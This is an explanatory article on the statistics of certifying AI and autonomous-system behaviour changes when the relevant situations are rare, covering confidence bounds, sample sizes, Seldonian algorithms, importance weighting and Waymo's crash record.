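# Making high-confidence changes to AI behaviour when the relevant situations are rare

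## What a high-confidence behaviour change is, and how a situation can be rare

A high-confidence behaviour change is a change to how an AI system acts that its developer makes only after showing, with a small, stated chance of error, that the changed system is safe enough. The change can be one new rule, such as how a driverless car responds to a stopped school bus, or a whole new version of a model. The system's current behaviour is the baseline behaviour, and it stays in place if the developer rejects the change. Machine-learning researchers have studied how to make such changes since at least the 2010s, often under the name "safe policy improvement", where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Drug regulators face a similar problem when they decide whether a new treatment can replace an old one.

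The difficulty comes from situations that are both dangerous and rare. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an account of a change for users in crisis, OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A model that failed on all of these messages but answered every other message well would still score 99.99% overall. Fixing every failure would raise the score by only 0.01 percentage points, a change that ordinary noise in the other 99.99% of messages can easily hide. If evaluators drew random samples of 10,000 messages, more than a third of the samples would contain none of these messages. The absolute number of such messages is still large, because deployed language models process billions of queries a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), and 0.01% of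 one billion is 100,000.

A useful safety claim has to be about the rare situation itself, called the target situation, rather than about average performance. Direct evidence, meaning observations of the system in the target situation, is scarce almost by definition. Developers can also use evidence from source situations, which are related to the target situation and better observed. Can anyone certify a claim about a rare situation before release, and what assumptions would that require?

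### The exact claim

Let p be the changed system's failure rate in the target situation. The developer or a regulator picks a safety limit b (the highest tolerable failure rate) and a small number δ. The claim is then that p is below b, with confidence 1 − δ. With b = 1% and δ = 5%, that means 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than one in a hundred target cases.

The confidence is a property of the procedure that approves the change. If p exceeds b, the procedure must have at most a δ chance of approving the change. Such an approval is a false pass, which statisticians call a type I error.

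In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh define the problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The user chooses a minimum performance and a probability δ, and the algorithm's probability of returning a policy below that minimum must be at most δ. If the data cannot support any change, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". They stress that calling a policy safe in this sense is a statement about belief given the data. The same policy can qualify on a large data set but not on a small one.

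The 2019 paper by Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, has the more general form:

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a(D) is what the algorithm produces from it, and g is a measure of undesirable behaviour that is positive when there is too much of it. Setting g equal to p − b gives the claim above, except in the boundary case p = b. Only D is random in this formula, so δ covers only bad luck in the data. It does not protect against bad behaviour that the user never thought to measure, as these researchers acknowledge.

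It also leaves open how failures are measured and how b is chosen, and b means nothing until both are settled. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a failure rate depends on how testers choose and sample their cases and on the rule for scoring an answer as harmful, as well as on the model. A stricter judge finds more failures in the same transcripts. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to fix the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, and statisticians to check whether a system complies. (Their δ is the failure limit itself, not the δ used here.) This separation seems right, because test data can't determine how much harm is acceptable. Aviation already has such limits, and a critical function like flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per working hour. Levy and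 Perl found no comparable figure in the EU AI Act or in the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

### Safe, no worse, or better

"The new version is safe" can mean three different things. The table applies each meaning to two invented systems, with a safety limit b of 1% and a margin m of 0.2 percentage points. The baseline's failure rate in the target situation is p₀.

| Claim | Condition | Baseline fails 40%, changed system 20% | Baseline fails 0.1%, changed system 0.5% |
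| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe in absolute terms | p < b | false | true |
| No worse than the baseline | p ≤ p₀ + m | true | false |
| Better than the baseline | p < p₀ | true | false |

A system that is better than the baseline is also no worse than it, but it may still be unsafe. A safe system can also be worse than the baseline. A developer whose baseline is as bad as the 40% one may have good reason to release the improvement, but this doesn't justify calling it safe.

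Comparative claims are popular partly because developers can make them when they cannot quantify absolute safety. Vehicle regulators have standard versions, two of which are described in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). Under "positive risk balance", an automated vehicle must carry less risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art human-driven one. Under the French principle GAMAB, a new system must be globally at least as good as existing ones. In reinforcement learning, the formula in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy performs no more than a margin below the baseline. If that margin is zero, showing that a policy is "no worse" takes the same evidence as showing that it is "better".

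*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The review found that comparative claims frequently rest on a baseline without stating how safe that baseline is known to be. This is a serious gap because a comparison supports an absolute claim only if the baseline's safety is known. If p₀ is at most b − m, then a system that is worse by no more than m stays within the limit. Medicine uses this reasoning when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, explains in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) how a comparison with an established drug can show that a new drug beats no treatment. The argument requires the established drug to work as well now as it did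 in its own trials, which the EMA calls the constancy assumption. Margins also add up, so five successive updates, each allowed to be 0.2 points worse than the last, can lose a full point, which is the entire safety limit in the table.

The EMA also notes that a trial unable to detect real differences makes two treatments look alike. This raises the chance of wrongly concluding "no worse", but not of wrongly concluding "better". An AI test full of easy cases that both versions pass has the same problem, so a finding of "no worse" deserves more suspicion the less certain it is that the test includes hard cases.

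### Thirty test cases

Suppose a developer stages the target situation 30 times. The safety limit is 10%, δ is 5%, and the rule is to approve the change only if the system never fails. If p is 10%, the chance of no failures in 30 trials is 0.9^30, or about 4.2%. The chance is smaller for any higher p, so the risk of a false pass is at most about 4.2%, which is within the 5% allowed.

Now suppose none of the 30 cases fails. If the true failure rate were 9.5%, this would happen 5% of the time, and at higher rates it would happen less often. So 9.5% is the upper confidence bound at 95% confidence, meaning that the method used to compute it gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. Both numbers are valid only if the cases are independent, and thirty rewordings of one test would provide much less evidence than thirty independent cases. Tighter bounds need many more cases. Kaur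 gives 299 for a bound of 1%.

Bayesian statistics handles the same data differently, and most methods for borrowing evidence use it. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, gives the standard definitions. The prior is a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the study. The likelihood is how probable the data are under each possible value of that quantity. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution after the study.

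Suppose, for simplicity, that p can only be 1% or 10%, and that the developer's prior gives each value a probability of 50%. The likelihood of 30 clean tests is 74% if p is 1% and 4.2% if p is 10%. After 30 clean tests, the posterior probability that p is 10% is therefore 4.2 / (4.2 + 74), or about 5%. A more pessimistic developer, who started with a 90% probability that p is 10%, would end with 34% after the same tests.

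The 4.2% is the chance of approving the change if the system is bad, and is the same for both developers, whereas the 34% is the chance that the system is bad after clean tests, and depends heavily on the prior. Evidence from source situations can inform that prior if there is reason beforehand to treat those situations as comparable with the target, a judgement statisticians call exchangeability. A prior can allow stronger conclusions from few tests, but a mistake in it can also make the result wrong.

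### Three kinds of rarity

Some situations are rare in use but can be produced at will. A driverless car spends little of its time near a school bus with flashing red lights, but anyone with a bus can create that situation in a car park. Waymo, the robotaxi company, tested its software on the school district's buses in Austin, Texas, in December 2025. It had announced a recall that month after a federal investigation into cars that illegally passed stopped school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent software fixes were sufficient. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the federal accident investigator NTSB, which is also examining incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026. By then the district had counted 24 violations and complained that they were continuing after both a November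 update and the recall, as Ekbatani reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

Staging a situation solves the shortage of cases, but the staged cases may not resemble the real ones. For test results to support conclusions about a system in use, Kaur separately requires enough cases to detect a difference and test inputs that represent those the system will meet. Success must also generalise beyond the particular items in the test, since a system may have learned only to pass those items.

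Some situations can't be staged, so developers have to wait for them to occur. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the outage triggered so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and that the delayed responses sometimes added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this problem, however often engineers repeated the test, and they can't cause a citywide outage to see how many cars behave at once. A simulation might have exposed the problem, but only if its builders had thought to model the queue of requests.

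Other situations have no precedent, so even waiting provides no direct evidence before they occur. The standard example in AI safety is a system that becomes much more capable than any before it and acts in the world with that capability for the first time. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the challenge as ensuring that an AI's motivations generalise safely to unfamiliar inputs "on the first safety-critical try". *Context disaster*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses an analogy with two barrels. Draws from one barrel can sometimes tell an observer something about the other if the barrels are similar, but more draws from the first do not show whether they are. According to the entry, people who expect alignment to be difficult would rate their surprise at about 1 out of 10 if good behaviour in development failed to carry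 over. That rating is a prior and is not based on a record of past cases.

### Rare situations and rare failures

A rare situation is different from a rare failure in a common situation, which can happen without any unusual circumstance. Jones and colleagues studied the second kind and found that many queries have a small chance, often below 1%, of producing a harmful output, so a query that seems harmless after one try can still go wrong on a later one. Evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, too few to reveal failures that appear only over billions.

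Two systems can have the same overall failure rate of one in a million but need quite different evidence. In the first, every message has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and establishing that by plain sampling would take millions of trials. In the second, failures occur only in a situation that makes up 0.01% of messages, where the system fails 1% of the time. A few hundred cases are informative if testers can stage that situation, but if they have to wait for it, they must go through about 10,000 messages to find each relevant one.

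Incident counts do not distinguish the two, because they usually lack a denominator. The Austin district's 24 violations show that the cars failed repeatedly. But without the number of stopped school buses that the cars handled correctly, the count cannot show the failure rate or whether the software update lowered it.

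## How many cases a safety claim needs

Testers can calculate an upper bound on a system's failure rate if they record how many cases it passed and how many it failed. The calculation is simplest when there are no failures, as in the example with 30 cases.

### The zero-failure bound

If a system fails each case independently with probability p, its chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

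p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent test cases produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With 30 cases it gives 10% instead of the exact 9.5%, and with 300 the error is below 0.01 percentage points.

Solving the formula for the number of cases shows how many clean cases a safety limit needs. The last column of the table shows how many messages testers must go through to collect them if they have to wait for a situation that occurs in one message in 10,000, about as rare as signs of psychosis or mania in OpenAI's estimate.

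| Safety limit | Clean cases needed | Messages to collect them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 290,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 300 million |

A tenfold stricter limit takes about ten times as many cases. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer. Going from 95% to 99% at the 1% limit raises the number only from 299 to 459. These numbers assume plain sampling, and methods that deliberately oversample failures can reduce them. Testers who wait for relevant messages to arrive also need a way to pick the 299 out of three million, and a filter that misses the hardest ones will make the system look safer than it is.

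Most systems that meet the 1% limit would not pass this test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. To have an 80% chance of passing, a system needs a failure rate of about 0.075%, or one failure in 1,340 cases. A developer can instead plan a longer test that allows some failures, using 473 cases if one failure is allowed or 628 if two are.

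However, developers have to set the plan before they see the data. Suppose a developer plans for 299 cases with no failures, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473 cases with one failure allowed. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of a false pass under this improvised rule is about 7.6%, even though either plan, fixed in advance, would have kept it below 5%.

### Comparing two versions

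Showing that one version is better than another usually takes more cases, because both failure rates are uncertain. Suppose the baseline fails in 2% of target cases and the changed system in 1%. The developer wants at most a 5% chance of declaring an improvement when there is none (a one-sided 5% test), and an 80% chance of detecting the real improvement (80% power). The standard approximation for the number of cases per version is

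n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p(1 − p)] / (p₀ − p)²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The term in square brackets is 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so n is about 1,800. The developer would expect about 36 failures from the baseline and 18 from the changed system in a test of that size. If the situation makes up one message in 10,000, each version has to process about 18 million messages.

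Because the difference is squared, small improvements take many cases to show. Showing a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1.5% takes about 8,500 cases per version. Showing that a new version is no worse than the old one can take even more. If both versions really fail 1% of the time, showing that the new one is at most 0.2 percentage points worse takes about 30,600 cases per version, or more than 300 million messages each.

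Testers can sometimes need fewer cases if they run both versions on the same ones. In the best case, the changed system fails only where the baseline also fails, so the versions disagree in 1% of cases and always in favour of the change. If the versions were equally good, five disagreements would all favour the change only one time in 32. About 670 shared cases give an 80% chance of seeing at least five disagreements. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, sharing cases barely reduces the number needed. Replaying recorded conversations is also imperfect because a user might have replied differently to the new version's answers.

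### One failure in a billion hours

These numbers are manageable for a 1% limit in a situation that testers can stage, but not for the limits that engineers set for catastrophic failures. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

The classic statement of this problem is by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They do not think the aviation limit is unreasonable, since it still leaves a chance of about 10% that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has at least one such failure in 30 years. Their argument is Bayesian. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure should give the system this chance of surviving another t hours:

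t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Without a strong prior, a system that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of lasting as long again, so even odds of surviving another billion hours require a billion hours of failure-free testing. A strong prior can replace the testing, but then nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. For example, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially believe in that median before testing begins.

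Littlewood and Strigini then look for evidence that could justify such a prior, and find little. If a development method has produced n successful products out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next product still has a one in 12 chance of falling short. Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to rule that out is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Similarly, after any change to an AI's behaviour, clean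 tests of the old version don't automatically count for the new one.

The same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testing one copy would take over 1.1 million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

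Their paper also describes an exception that is relevant to rare situations. Testers need far less time for a system that seldom receives inputs and that they can run much faster than real time. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years, and at one input a month it falls to 16 days. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because a flight control system receives ten or more inputs per second. A language model in a rare situation is closer to the exception, provided that testers can stage the situation and run many copies at once. However, Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether an answer is correct can take much longer than producing it, and this would probably be true for a language model in a sensitive conversation.

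Neither paper shows that extremely reliable software can't exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for this came from operating many switches after the decision to use them had been made.

### Self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, a US research organisation, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. If there are deaths,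 measuring the rate to within 20% requires about 96 of them, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

*Driving to Safety* concludes that test-driving alone cannot show before release that self-driving cars are safe in terms of deaths and injuries. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this and two similar studies rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. That is a fair criticism of the larger figures, but the figure of 275 million miles comes from the exact zero-failure formula, which does not use the normal distribution.

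Ten years later, there is a driving record to compare with the forecast. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
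| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The mileage is enough to settle these three comparisons, even though the last one rests on only about three crashes. A few events are enough when the difference is this large. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes over the same distance, and the upper end of a 95% interval around three crashes is about nine.

Research from outside the company also shows a lower crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in only one of the four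 cities, Austin.

Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category, because they are too rare for its miles so far to give a statistically significant result. A fleet with the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used would be involved in about three deaths on average over 271 million miles, and would have a 5.2% chance of none. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is below the national rate. With one death, it would take about 435 million miles. The national rate is only a rough comparison, since crash rates vary a lot by location and Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average.

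The safety engineer Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match average human drivers. That estimate is out of date because it assumed 50,000 rides a week, and the fleet has since grown. It also assumed that no software update would ever create a new defect, and this caveat still applies.

Several narrower questions are also open. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them. Its cars had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment where human drivers would have had 13, a difference that is not statistically significant. The cities in the data have no appreciable snowfall. The data count only crashes, so they don't include cases where a car illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

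The most important limitation for behaviour changes is that Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them up would leave too little data for each. The record is therefore strong evidence about the fleet over several years, but much weaker evidence about the latest release, which Waymo approves through a separate process before deployment.

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) treat a constant failure rate as a reasonable first approximation for a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions, but not after a significant software update or a move to another country. They also think that mileage calculations ignore too much of what developers know before road testing, and propose conservative Bayesian inference, which uses only the parts of a prior that an assessor can justify. One of the researchers nevertheless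 defended best-case calculations in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, arguing that a claim is certainly overoptimistic if the evidence for it would be insufficient even if nothing changed.

### When a thousand runs are not a thousand cases

All the numbers so far depend on two assumptions: every case has the same failure probability, and the result of one case carries no information about the next. Testers can satisfy both by drawing cases independently and at random from all the situations the claim covers. The failure probability is then an average over those situations.

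*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) argues that a single failure rate is rarely adequate for machine-learning components, because their performance depends strongly on context. A vision system, for example, is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. The paper divides the operating conditions into situations, such as the eight combinations of rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night, and estimates a failure rate for each. If the eight are equally common, an average failure rate of 1% could mean 8% in one and none in the others. Showing that each situation meets a 1% limit takes 299 cases without a failure in each, or 2,392 in total.

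Independence is harder to achieve with software than with people, because cars running the same software share all its flaws, while human drivers differ in their habits and weaknesses. Miles driven by those cars are still useful evidence if they cover varied traffic and roads, which test the shared software in different ways. But if testers give a thousand copies of a model nearly the same case, they learn little more than they would from testing one copy.

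Separately written programs can also fail on the same inputs. In experiments with software from different teams, combining versions helped much less than it would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. When one version fails, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. Asking a second model to check the first will therefore catch fewer errors than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

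A formula from survey statistics shows how much near-identical cases are worth. Suppose testers write k scenarios and run m variants of each, so that there are N = k × m runs. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two runs of the same scenario, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Each run then shares some of its luck with the m − 1 others in its scenario, and this multiplies the variance of the measured failure rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective number of cases is

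N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to 1,000 clean runs, made up of 20 scenarios with 50 rewordings each.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of cases | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

Putting the effective number into the zero-failure bound gives an approximate answer, because the exact bound depends on how failures are spread over the scenarios. With ρ at 0.5, the bound is 7.5% if the system never fails in some scenarios and fails about half the time in the rest. It is about 3.3% if the scenarios' failure rates follow a beta distribution, a common modelling choice. Both bounds are more than ten times the 0.3% that a developer would get by counting runs.

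Adding more rewordings of each scenario hardly helps. With k scenarios and a correlation of ρ between results from the same scenario, the effective number of cases can't exceed k/ρ, which is 40 in this example, however many rewordings are run. Running 300 independently drawn scenarios once each, with no failures, is enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

Testers also can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because the results don't vary and so can't show whether runs of the same scenario are correlated. They have to estimate it from earlier tests with failures, or assume that ρ is 1 and count scenarios rather than runs. Even that count can overstate the evidence if one person or one model wrote all the scenarios and overlooked the same difficulty in each.

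What counts as one case also depends on the claim. The San Francisco blackout gave Waymo thousands of cases of a car at a dark traffic signal, but only one case of a fleet in a citywide power cut.

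## Algorithms that keep the old behaviour unless a test is passed

A developer can build the safety test into the algorithm that produces the behaviour change. The algorithm returns a new policy only if the data support it, and otherwise keeps the baseline. Thomas and colleagues described a general framework for such algorithms in 2019 and called them Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

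Ordinary machine-learning algorithms search for the policy with the highest estimated score. A developer who wants to prevent some harm can subtract a penalty for it from the score, but has to guess how large the penalty should be. Even a well-chosen penalty gives no guarantee, because a harmful policy can get the highest estimate by chance.

### The steps

A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

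1. The user chooses δ and defines g, which is above zero when there is too much undesirable behaviour.
2. The algorithm splits the data in two. One of the 2019 algorithms puts 20% in the first part and 80% in the second.
3. Using only the first part, it picks one candidate that it predicts will perform well and pass the coming test.
4. Using only the second part, it computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g.
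5. If the bound is at or below zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The user has to recognise undesirable behaviour, but doesn't need to know which policies cause it. In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. They defined g as the gap between the average prediction errors for men and women, minus a tolerance of 0.05 grade points. Standard algorithms produced a gap of about 0.3 points, according to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work. The Seldonian algorithms kept the gap within 0.05.

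Step 2 is necessary because a search favours candidates that were lucky on the data it used. If an algorithm tests two unsafe policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 10%. With 100 unsafe policies whose results are independent, it would be 99.4%. Testing a single candidate on fresh data brings the chance back to 5%, but only for the first test. If a developer gets "No Solution Found", adjusts the candidate and tests it again on the same data, the chance of a false pass can rise above 5% again.

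For step 4, an algorithm can use Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for any independent outcomes within a known range. It can also use Student's t-test, which usually gives a tighter bound but assumes that the sample average is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use such approximations "quasi-Seldonian", because they only approximately limit their error rate to δ.

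### The insulin experiment

Thomas and colleagues also tested the idea on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a person with this condition can use a formula to work out how much insulin to inject:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

CF and CR are settings that differ from person to person. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal, and too little leaves blood sugar high.

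The patient was a simulated adult in a metabolic simulator that the FDA accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The experiment assumed that a physician had proposed a range for each setting, 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and each day used a random pair of values from these ranges. The algorithm could replace the full range with one of 27 smaller ones, each a quarter of its size, but only if a test showed with 95% confidence that the change would not increase low blood sugar, using a measure that gave large drops more weight. Because there were so few candidates, the algorithm tested all 27 on the same records instead of splitting the data, and made each test stricter to compensate.

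Over 200 trials, the algorithm sometimes found an acceptable change after about one month of data, and always did after about five months. It never returned a change that increased low blood sugar. The same algorithm without the constraint always returned a change, and with little data those changes often made low blood sugar more common. The unconstrained version needed about 75 days of data to become safe 95% of the time, which is roughly when the constrained version began to return changes frequently, so the guarantee added little delay.

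This is good evidence that the method can work with realistic amounts of data, but the conditions were favourable. The algorithm used a rough model of the patient to reduce noise, and without that model it accepted some harmful changes, though in well under 5% of trials. Time spent with high blood sugar often increased, because the constraint did not cover it. Every simulated day also provided a graded measurement of the harm. When Thomas and colleagues counted only the time below a fixed danger threshold, the algorithm needed more data, probably because most measurements then contributed nothing. This problem is much more severe when the target situation is rare.

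### Judging a new policy from old records

The insulin algorithm never tried out the 27 candidates separately. It estimated their effects from records of the original policy, using a technique called importance weighting. In their 2015 paper on high-confidence policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues used the same technique to test new policies before deployment. Each record is a sequence of situations s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …, with a total outcome R. The estimate from one record is

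R × [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × [π_new(a₂|s₂) / π_old(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in situation s. The product of the ratios, called the importance weight, is large if the new policy is more likely than the old one to take the recorded actions, and small if it is less likely. Averaging these estimates over many records gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance, provided that the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

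Suppose a chatbot refers 20% of users in some situation to a human, and a proposed version would refer 80%. We can estimate the new version's failure rate without deploying it, by reweighting 100 conversations recorded under the old one. Of these, 2 of the 20 referred conversations went badly, and so did 40 of the 80 others. Each referred conversation gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each of the others gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted number of failures is 2 × 4 + 40 × 0.25 = 18, so the estimated failure rate of the new version is 18%, compared with 42% for the old one.

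The 2015 algorithm uses a fifth of the records to find a candidate. It uses the rest to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, and returns the candidate only if this bound reaches the required minimum. On Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak simulated car must get up a hill, the algorithm could improve the policy after 900 recorded attempts, using a bound that doesn't assume normality. A method that keeps candidates closer to the old policy reduced this to 400, and an approximate bound based on resampling the data needed as few as 50. When the procedure was repeated to make successive improvements, fewer than 0.6% of the Mountain Car policies that passed were below the minimum; the allowed rate was 5%. No policies that passed were below the minimum in a simple grid puzzle or in an advertising task built from a large company's data.

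The guarantee assumes that the future resembles the past, and Thomas and colleagues warn that it is only approximate when it doesn't. The guarantee also applies to each change separately. If a developer makes ten changes, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass can be as high as 50%.

### What rarity does to the test

For outcomes between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives this upper bound on the true mean:

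observed mean + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The table shows how much the second term adds at δ = 5%, next to the exact zero-failure bound for the same number of cases.

| Cases n | Added by Hoeffding's bound | Exact bound with no failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 15,000 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

A developer using Hoeffding's bound needs about 15,000 clean cases to show that a failure rate is below 1%, compared with 299 using the exact bound. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it allows for outcomes that vary as much as possible, while outcomes that are almost always zero vary very little. An algorithm that only records pass or fail can use the exact bound in step 4, but it still needs the 299 cases.

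The t-test can pass a change too easily when failures are rare. It estimates uncertainty from the variation in the data, so if no failures occur in the test, its upper bound on the failure rate is exactly zero, however few cases there were. Suppose the safety limit is 1% and the changed system fails 5% of the time. The system has a 36% chance of getting through 20 cases without a failure and so passing, although a test at 95% confidence is meant to limit that chance to 5%. Quasi-Seldonian algorithms that rely on the t-test are therefore unsuitable for rare failures unless the test set is large enough to contain a fair number of them.

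Importance weighting makes the shortage worse when the old policy rarely took the actions the new one would take. If the old policy took the new action 1% of the time and the new policy always takes it, each record with that action gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100, and all other records get zero. Out of 1,000 records of the target situation, only about ten show the results of the new action. Weighted outcomes range from 0 to 100, so Hoeffding's bound adds 3.9 to the estimated failure rate at n = 1,000, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 1. Bringing that margin back down to 0.04 would take ten million records. Weights also multiply over a sequence, so three such actions in a row give a weight of one million.

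If the target situation makes up one message in 10,000, only one message in a million shows the new action in that situation. Collecting 299 examples would take about 300 million messages. If the old policy never took the action, no number of records is enough. This is common with software that follows fixed rules. In that case, a developer has to stage the situation or let the system try the new action in real use. The insulin experiment avoided the problem only because the settings varied from day to day.

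A developer can also limit the weights by limiting how much the policy changes. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) blends a safe policy with an optimised but untested one. It uses records from the safe policy to determine how far the blend can move towards the optimised policy while keeping the expected loss below a level the user chooses. This allows a partial change, whereas earlier methods accept or reject the whole candidate. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate limits improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on molecules that could not be made.

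The loss in this guarantee is averaged over all situations, so it can be low even if the new policy does badly in a rare one. But a cap on the ratio between new and old probabilities limits failures in every situation. If no response is ever more than five times as likely as before, the failure rate in any situation is at most five times the baseline's rate there. For example, if the baseline fails 0.1% of the time in the target situation, the new policy fails at most 0.5% of the time. The developer can establish this limit without testing the new policy, but has to know the baseline's failure rate in that situation.

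Another option is to add data from elsewhere. *PERRY* (2025) describes ways to compute confidence intervals for a new policy's performance from old records and auxiliary data. Unlike the intervals from earlier methods, these consistently covered the true values in simulated robotics, healthcare and inventory tasks and on a real hospital data set.

### Environments not seen in training

The methods described so far are for policies that will be used in the same environment the old records came from. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents Seldonian algorithms for policies that will also be used in new environments, such as buildings a robot has never entered. The algorithms train in some environments and give a probabilistic guarantee of safety in others, provided that the new environments come from the same distribution as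 the training ones.

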